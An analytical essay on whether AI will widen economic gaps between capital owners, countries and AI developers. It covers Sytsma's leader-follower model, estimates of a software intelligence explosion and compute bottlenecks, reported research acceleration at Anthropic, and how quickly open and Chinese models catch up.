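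In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the prediction and the remedy. He argues that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and then stop. It would approach 100% only if capital could replace labour perfectly, or if returns stayed high enough to keep people investing forever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are.

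Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, a tax makes them invest less, and wages fall because workers have fewer machines. This is a serious objection to the tax but a weaker one to the prediction of great inequality, because if 70% of income went to capital and its ownership did not change, most people would still receive a small part of the total.

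A more basic objection is that people may not own the capital. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the essay's assumptions but doubts several unstated ones. People would have to keep their property, make sensible decisions in a world of much cleverer machines, and live under a government that could still enforce its laws. If AI systems could own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. One reader of the original essay similarly argued that AI systems would know better than people which new investments were valuable and would buy them first.

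Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if someone else owned a galaxy. But he agrees that people have good reason to fear wealth that turns into power. The same arithmetic would then favour the people or AI systems that saved the most, and a comfortable majority could still lose its say over how those savers used their wealth.

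### A second Great Divergence

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest of the world around the time of the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could cause a second one, and notes that some countries already have a clear lead in investment, performance and adoption. The paper also promotes the Trump administration's aim of American dominance in AI, so it is not a neutral forecast.

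The first divergence did not keep widening everywhere. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import modern equipment and put their workers to better use. If a rich country has ten times the income per person of a poor one, and the rich country grows at 2% a year while the poor one grows at 4%, the ratio halves in about 36 years. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation, when extra workers no longer make a machine more productive. A country with a tenth of a rich country's capital per person would then continue to have about a tenth of its income per person. Natural resources would help only a few countries, since resources earn about 5% of world income and foreigners often own them.

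That argument explains why a gap might last, but not why it would grow. For the ratio to increase, the richer country would also have to save more, earn higher returns or, as Davidson argued, grow faster because it was larger.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also fails on location. Early factories needed workers and skilled mechanics nearby, but Trammell and Patel think fully automated ones could go almost anywhere. A poor country might therefore narrow the gap in output with rich countries but not the gap in income, because most of the income would go to owners abroad. Its government could tax or seize the factories, as governments have done with foreign-owned oil fields, unless the owners could switch off the machines remotely.

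## A model of leader and follower in which either can happen

Copying might shrink a country's lead in AI while the country's spending on chips widens it again. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a model that includes both. Sytsma (2026) built one for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc. Both have AI that can do any job a person can do.

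Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback widens the leader's advantage until no realistic policy lets the follower restore the balance. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of the lead, whereas Sytsma's term depends on how the lead changes over time. Even a small lead can qualify if economic feedback keeps widening it. Having a decisive economic advantage also doesn't imply that the leader could win a war or give the follower orders.

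### Three gaps

The model tracks a technology gap T (how productive each economy's methods are), a deployment gap D (how much work people and AI together do per human worker) and a hardware gap H (how much capacity each economy has to run AI). These produce a gap Y in income per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 ten times as much and 4.6 a hundred times as much.

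The gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The model uses min(D, H), the smaller of the two gaps, because an economy learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The term max(D − H, 0) is zero unless the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware.

| Parameter | What it controls | Range per year | Basis for the range |
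|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; forecasts of automated research |
| λ₂ | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λ₃ | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
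| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | Deliberately wide |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Today's cloud spending up to a wartime effort |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Deliberately wide |

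If the leader is twice as good as the follower in both technology and deployment, its income per person is at first about 2.6 times the follower's. The ratio rises to four as the leader builds ordinary factories and machines to match. Slow investment delays that rise but, when hardware is plentiful, doesn't affect whether the lead eventually grows or shrinks.

### When a lead sustains itself

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the head starts are over. Copying shrinks the technology gap at rate d₁ and the deployment gap at rate d₂ (λ₁ and λ₂ without their minus signs). Meanwhile, better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use provides data and experience that improve the technology.

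Each gap holds steady when the feedback from the other gap exactly replaces what it loses:

d₁T = βD and d₂D = ρT

Multiplying these two equations and cancelling T and D gives βρ = d₁d₂. The lead therefore grows if the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates.

The table shows what happens if both gaps decay at 0.2 a year and the leader starts ahead by a factor of 1.2 in both technology and deployment. At that rate, a gap halves in about three and a half years if nothing adds to it.

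| β and ρ (each) | βρ, compared with d₁d₂ = 0.04 | Growth rate of the log gap | Ratio in each after 3 years | Ratio in each after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 a year | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.7 a year | 4.4 | about 420 |

The bottom row shows compounding in the strict sense. Sytsma calls the loop behind it the development flywheel. The loop doesn't require self-improving AI, and it works even though the follower copies the leader's technology. But both feedbacks have to be strong enough. If β were 0.9 and ρ only 0.04, their product would be 0.036 and the lead would slowly disappear.

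The growth in the bottom row also can't continue for long, because after ten years the ratio would be a number with 87 digits. The equations may be a reasonable guide to whether a small lead starts to grow, but not to how large it eventually gets.

If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap grows even without the other feedbacks, so there is no threshold to cross. Sytsma assumes that those feedbacks are never negative, so nothing in the model can reverse the growth. The growth may still be very slow. With λ₁ at 0.02 and no other feedback, the log gap takes about 35 years to double.

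### What a shortage of hardware changes

The flywheel in the table would soon run short of chips. Once the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, H replaces D as the source of both learning and income. Better technology makes the leader want to use more AI, but the leader can't do so without more hardware, so ρ drops out of the condition for growth. In the new loop, income buys hardware, more hardware lets the leader use more AI, and using more AI improves its technology and raises its income.

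If ordinary capital adjusts quickly and the hardware gap decays at a rate d₃, the gaps hold steady when d₁T = βH and d₃H = μ(T + H). Combining these shows that the lead grows if:

μ > d₁d₃ / (β + d₁)

With both decay rates at 0.2 and β at 0.9, the threshold for μ is about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, this corresponds to devoting roughly 3.6% of national income to AI infrastructure. If μ is 0.1, the top of the range, the log gap grows at about 0.15 a year, compared with the 0.7 it reached without the hardware limit. If μ is 0.01, the gap shrinks by about 10% a year.

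A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because a follower with less income can't afford to build as much. If the leader learned nothing from wider use of AI (β = 0), though, μ would have to exceed the rate at which the hardware gap decays for that gap to grow. In Sytsma's simulations, μ never exceeds 0.1 and the decay rate never falls below about 0.1, so reinvestment alone cannot widen the gap.

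### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with random parameters. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. For each combination of head start and adjustment speed, between 20% and 24% of runs converged.

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two populations were equal and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten.

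The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, diverged but never reached a hundredfold gap. In these, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. Sytsma's definition looks too broad, since most people wouldn't call a 30% lead decisive.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not make divergence more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start had a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows, and the head start affects only how soon it becomes large.

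Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λ₁. Of the rest, 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware and two through the flywheel alone.

The 96% partly reflects which values Sytsma chose to try. The computer drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of runs had a positive value and diverged by construction. It is more informative to compare the two groups:

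| | λ₁ positive | λ₁ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share of the group | about 78% | about 5% |
| Typical time to a hundredfold gap | about 10 years | about 14.5 years |

The typical times are medians from a shorter article by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, in which the fastest runs took about three years. All the converging runs are in the right-hand column, where technology doesn't reinforce itself. They make up a little over half of the runs there, so convergence and divergence are about equally likely in the model under that condition, and extreme gaps are rare.

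These shares depend on the range from which Sytsma drew λ₁, so they aren't real-world probabilities. If Sytsma had drawn λ₁ from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the values would have been positive, and the share of converging runs would have risen from about 21% to about 42%. Sytsma checked that other changes, such as using a fiftyfold threshold instead of a hundredfold one, make little difference, but those checks don't address how likely λ₁ is to be positive.

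### Where the upper limit comes from

Sytsma calculates the upper limit of 0.50 for λ₁ from the recent growth in software efficiency. Efficiency has doubled about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year to that rate. He also assumes that half of this added growth improves technology in the broad sense, and that a quarter of the advantage stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and a quarter gives about 0.5.

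Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress partly support the figure of one half, but the figure of one quarter is only an assumption about diffusion. If followers could copy nearly everything, the result would be close to zero.

The calculation also doesn't match the model's equation. In the calculation, the leader's technology improves 0.5 a year faster than the follower's, whatever the gap. But the equation multiplies that figure, λ₁, by the gap, so the leader's advantage in growth rises as the gap widens. The two versions give the same advantage only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Starting from a 10% lead, the fixed advantage would widen the gap much faster in the first year, but after ten years the technology ratio would be about 160 with the fixed advantage and about 1.4 million with the model's equation.

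### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The first, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

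| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted if technology reinforces itself | Hundredfold gap averted if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to avert the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without.

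The contrast makes sense, because denial can break a loop that runs through hardware, while self-reinforcing technology keeps growing on its own. But the low figures also depend on how much each policy changes the parameters. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, and positive values go up to 0.5, so only about one in eight of them turn negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better in the simulations. The 92.8% is also less certain, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

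In the model, the policies cost the follower nothing, although its income per person is only a fifth of the leader's when it acts. The follower would also need to control something the leader can't easily replace. American export controls on chips work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, mostly because he defines success as keeping the gap below a hundredfold until year 20. If the log gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.15 a year, a twofold lead takes about 13 years to become hundredfold, and a fivefold lead takes seven. Acting early therefore leaves more time before the gap reaches a hundredfold, but a policy strong enough to shrink the gap would do so whenever it began. In runs without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about as well at moderately larger gaps as at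 small ones.

### If catching up gets easier as the gap widens

A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so catch-up might get stronger as the gap widens. Sytsma accepts that this would stop the lead from growing without limit. The lead can still become very large, however. Suppose the natural log of the ratio between leader and follower would otherwise grow by 0.7 a year, and each unit of this log gap lowers that rate by 0.3. The gap then stops growing when the leader is at about ten times the follower's level. If each unit lowers the rate by only 0.15, it stops at about a hundred times.

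*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Suppose the leader gains 2 points of capability a month, the follower's own research gains 0.5, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap. The gap settles at 15 points, where diffusion adds 1.5 points a month and the follower gains 2 in total, the same as the leader. This basic version assumes the leader's speed is constant, so it leaves out the feedback that makes leads grow in Sytsma's model.

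In Gan's model, the follower can also overtake the leader if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research. In Sytsma's model, the follower can at most draw level, so the model is poorly suited to a rivalry in which the lead changes hands.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it takes 4.4 months.

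### What the model leaves out

In the model, research needs no chips, which is the most important omission for a question about compute. Hardware limits how widely an economy can use AI, and so how much it learns from using it, but hardware doesn't affect λ₁T, the term for technology's self-reinforcing growth. Sytsma left out a direct link between hardware and research for simplicity. A leader with self-reinforcing technology can therefore keep improving it however few chips it has, so the model probably exaggerates how easily such a lead grows.

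The model also has only two parties and no trade in goods between them. With more parties, the followers could combine against the leader or, as Forethought argued, outgrow it by trading with each other. Sytsma's income gap is per person, so it is an incomplete guide to national power. If a country of 5 million people had a hundred times the income per person of a country of 1.4 billion, its economy would still be smaller.

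The model also assumes that AI can do every human job, which makes large gaps more likely while people still do much of the work. If some jobs still need people, deploying more AI adds less to output, and the feedback from deployment is weaker. Sytsma finds that this would change how quickly a decisive advantage could emerge but would not rule one out.

The results are about economies and don't apply directly to AI agents. Two agents that run the same open-weight model have no technology gap, even if one is much richer. An agent's experience might improve a later model if the developer trains on it, but every copy of that model would then benefit. The equations fit developers better, because a developer can learn from its users and spend its revenue on chips. But a developer can also raise money from investors, so its spending on hardware depends less on its current income than a country's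 does.

### The parameters that separate the three views

People who expect leads to grow mostly think that λ₁ is positive, or will be once AI does most AI research. People who expect leads to erode think it is well below zero, because methods spread faster than the leader can improve them. Since λ₁ combines the speed of research with the speed of copying, we can't determine its sign from evidence about only one of them. It may also change over time. One reader of Forethought's essay argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the important secrets. In that case, today's rate of diffusion would be a poor guide to the rate after automation, though rivals could still learn from any model the leader sold access to.

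If λ₁ is negative, the dispute is then about β, the amount a leader learns from wider use of its AI. For those who think power follows compute, two other parameters are important: μ, which governs how far income buys a lead in hardware, and λ₃, which governs how quickly followers can build their own hardware. They would also want a parameter, missing from the model, for how much a shortage of chips slows research itself.

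## Whether AI research speeds itself up, and whether chips limit it

If AI speeds up AI research, a developer with a better model does its research faster and might extend its lead without buying more chips. The opposing argument is that research consists largely of experiments, which need chips however clever the researchers are. Both arguments are about developers or the field as a whole, so we can infer little from them about agents that are already running, which don't train their own successors.

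### Why the threshold is one

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a hypothetical developer whose chips can run one AI researcher. This researcher writes one paper a month, and every two papers double the efficiency of the developer's software at first. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

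| Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | r |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last (2, 6, 18, 54) | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| Twice as many (2, 4, 8, 16) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| One and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5, 6.75) | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.7 |

The last column gives r, the returns to software research (doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research effort). It makes Bostrom's comparison between design effort and recalcitrance measurable. Research gets harder in all three rows, but if r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so physical limits would have to slow progress before then.

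Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of software takes one month once AI does all the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would take less than three months.

### Estimates of r

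To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median improvement was about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
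|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant of these. But it describes how much compute developers need to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers they can deploy depends on how much compute they need to run each one.

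Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They think r might be up to twice as high if they count improvements made after the main training run, and up to twice as high again because AI also gains new abilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But developers' stock of chips was growing throughout the period, and many discoveries may have depended on that growth, so for fixed hardware they cut the range to 0.5 to 2, with the threshold in the middle.

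Davidson and Houlden forecast the size of the effect in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a developer that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in labour to speed up software progress only about eightfold at first (range 2 to 32). They take r to be about 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) and assume it falls as software approaches its limits.

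In their simulations, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent rate would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Fitting more than three years into one doesn't require r to be above 1. They assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so an eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. Fitting ten years into one would require further acceleration or a much larger initial speed-up.

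The estimate of the initial boost is uncertain because it rests partly on a survey of five researchers. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

### One number or two

A more basic criticism is that both papers measure research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

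Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. Under his central assumptions, if AI can do half the tasks, a developer with unlimited AI labour would still do only about six times as much research as its human staff could do alone, because the other half would still depend on people. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times. But if AI learns more tasks without doing more work per chip, the developer only spreads the same chips over more work. Progress therefore accelerates only if the range of tasks and the work done per chip both increase fast enough.

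He calculates a separate return for each, with a threshold of 1 for both. The return is 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

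Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. The lowest estimate comes from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which retrained older models with and without particular innovations. It accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits don't grow with the size of the model. If that is right, a developer with fixed chips would improve its software far more slowly than the historical record suggests.

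### When thinking can't replace experiments

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include them through a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is very high, research effort is close to a weighted average of the two, so plenty of either is enough, and when σ is close to zero, research effort is close to whichever is smaller.

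The table gives chips and labour equal weight and holds the chips fixed. Research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a σ of 0.5, AI researchers can at most double the research effort, however many there are. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if improvements made later ones easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of humans could also make progress accelerate without limit, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

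If σ is above 1, a shortage of chips does not impose a ceiling, and the outcome depends on r, as before. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1. In that case, r has to exceed 2 if chips and labour have equal weight, although their estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a reduction for this.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as pay rose relative to the price of computing. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as the raw number of calculations, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace chips. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its leading models, they got −0.10, which is impossible in the formula but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

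The two estimates differ because leading models grew so quickly that experiments on them became more expensive, even as computation became much cheaper relative to staff. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a developer could run, which is supposed to vary. Epoch AI's figures also suggest a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when final training runs took less than a tenth of its research and development compute budget. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with several other economists,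 still called their results inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson answer the objection that compute limits AI research by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Extra AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

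These savings help less if experiments have to grow with the leading model. A developer that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments of a given size, but it can also train a stronger leading model on the same chips, which raises the size of a useful experiment. If it can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but this fixed advantage doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

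Training time may also limit the speedup, since a large run can take months. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

### What developers have measured

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the threshold in terms a developer could check, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Given rough estimates of the other quantities, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

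Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, which would make the gain per point even lower. But the recent gain may be higher than this average, since the paper also suggests that the gain per point has been rising.

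Developers publish several other measures, most of which outsiders can't check.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
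| Running AI for coding, as a share of OpenAI's research compute | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using its best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Staff estimates gathered by METR |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data |

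More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a larger share of compute measures OpenAI's inputs rather than its results. Anthropic has also divided its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company publishes only totals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, again by its own measurements.

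METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

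METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company had made roughly two years of progress in one, and that the speed-up was plausibly between 1.5 and 2.8 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

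Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had not reached a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put it at no less than 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, and then at about 1.7 times. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Even the lower figures exceed some researchers' predictions, such as Ryan Greenblatt's of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

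Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains far larger than the speedup in AI progress measured by the benchmarks. They may be exaggerating, but there would also be a gap if AI couldn't speed up some of the work. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

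The twelvefold estimate is also twice what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If it were accurate, and the new model were less than five points better on the capabilities index, the recent gain would exceed 15% per point. This is a reason to keep measuring, but not evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the estimates come from informal polls and faster staff don't speed up every part of research.

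A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. A large initial boost is possible even with an r below 1, and Anthropic's number of chips was not fixed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but extra chips for experiments or for running AI researchers could still have contributed. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

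Outsiders therefore depend on METR's judgement about the company with the strongest evidence, and have much less evidence about other companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

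### Who gets the acceleration

Faster research widens the gap between developers only if the leader gets more of the benefit. Suppose software normally becomes twice as good every six months and the leader is six months ahead, so its software is twice as good as the other developer's. Then suppose AI doubles the pace of research. The table shows the gap two years later if neither developer copies the other.

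| Who speeds up | Leader's software as a multiple of the follower's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both, on the same day | 2 | 3 months |
| Each, on reaching the leader's starting level | 4 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 32 | 30 months |

The first case might arise if both developers bought the same AI research assistant. In the second, the leader gains a temporary advantage, but the follower never reverses it and stays six months behind. The third requires the leader to keep both its models and its methods to itself. For the same reason, in Sytsma's model for RAND, faster research makes technology self-reinforcing only if the leader keeps enough of the gain.

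Anthropic's recent acceleration fits the first case badly, because it relied on models Anthropic had not released. McCandlish's reason for the redactions also suggests that the company knows something useful that its rivals don't. But OpenAI reports rapid automation of its own research, so the third case doesn't describe the two companies well either.

Even a large lead in research might cover only a narrow range of tasks. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI is more likely to accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then improve its algorithms very quickly while its models got better at running a business only slowly. Some gains would also run out. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed.

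A developer with fewer chips can use better software to narrow the gap with a rival only if research labour can replace large experiments. In the earlier example, developer A has ten times the chips and developer B has software three times as efficient. If large experiments are essential, A can run ten times as many, and B's better software helps little. If labour can replace them, both developers can rely on AI researchers, but those also run on chips, and A can run about 3.3 times as many as B.

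Ten times the chips would probably not make research ten times as fast. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. By that estimate, if A's software becomes twice as good every six months, B's would take ten months to do the same with a tenth of the chips. If they started with equal software and neither copied the other, A's software would be about three times as good as B's after two years, and A would also have ten times the chips to run it on.

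## How quickly followers have caught up so far

AI developers copy each other, and since 2024 followers have usually matched the best released model in less than a year. Most of the evidence compares models grouped by country or by whether anyone can download them. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its parameters private.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these measurements, most of them based on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* deals with hacking.

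| Follower and leader | What the tests cover | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| | Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| | Assembling IKEA furniture, judged from photos | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
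| Chinese and American models | General capability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| | Several fields | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |

### What counts as catching up

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that the gap between open and closed models has grown, because Epoch AI changed its method. For the 2025 estimate, it took each score that closed models had reached and measured how long open models needed to match it. It left out scores that no open model had reached yet, so the estimate would be slow to reflect a growing gap. For the 2026 estimate, it took the best open model on each day and measured how long ago a closed model had first surpassed it. The 2025 estimate also had a wide 90% confidence interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

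The measured lag depends on what "no better" means. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably somewhat worse can still qualify. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag rises from four months to six.

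AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on.

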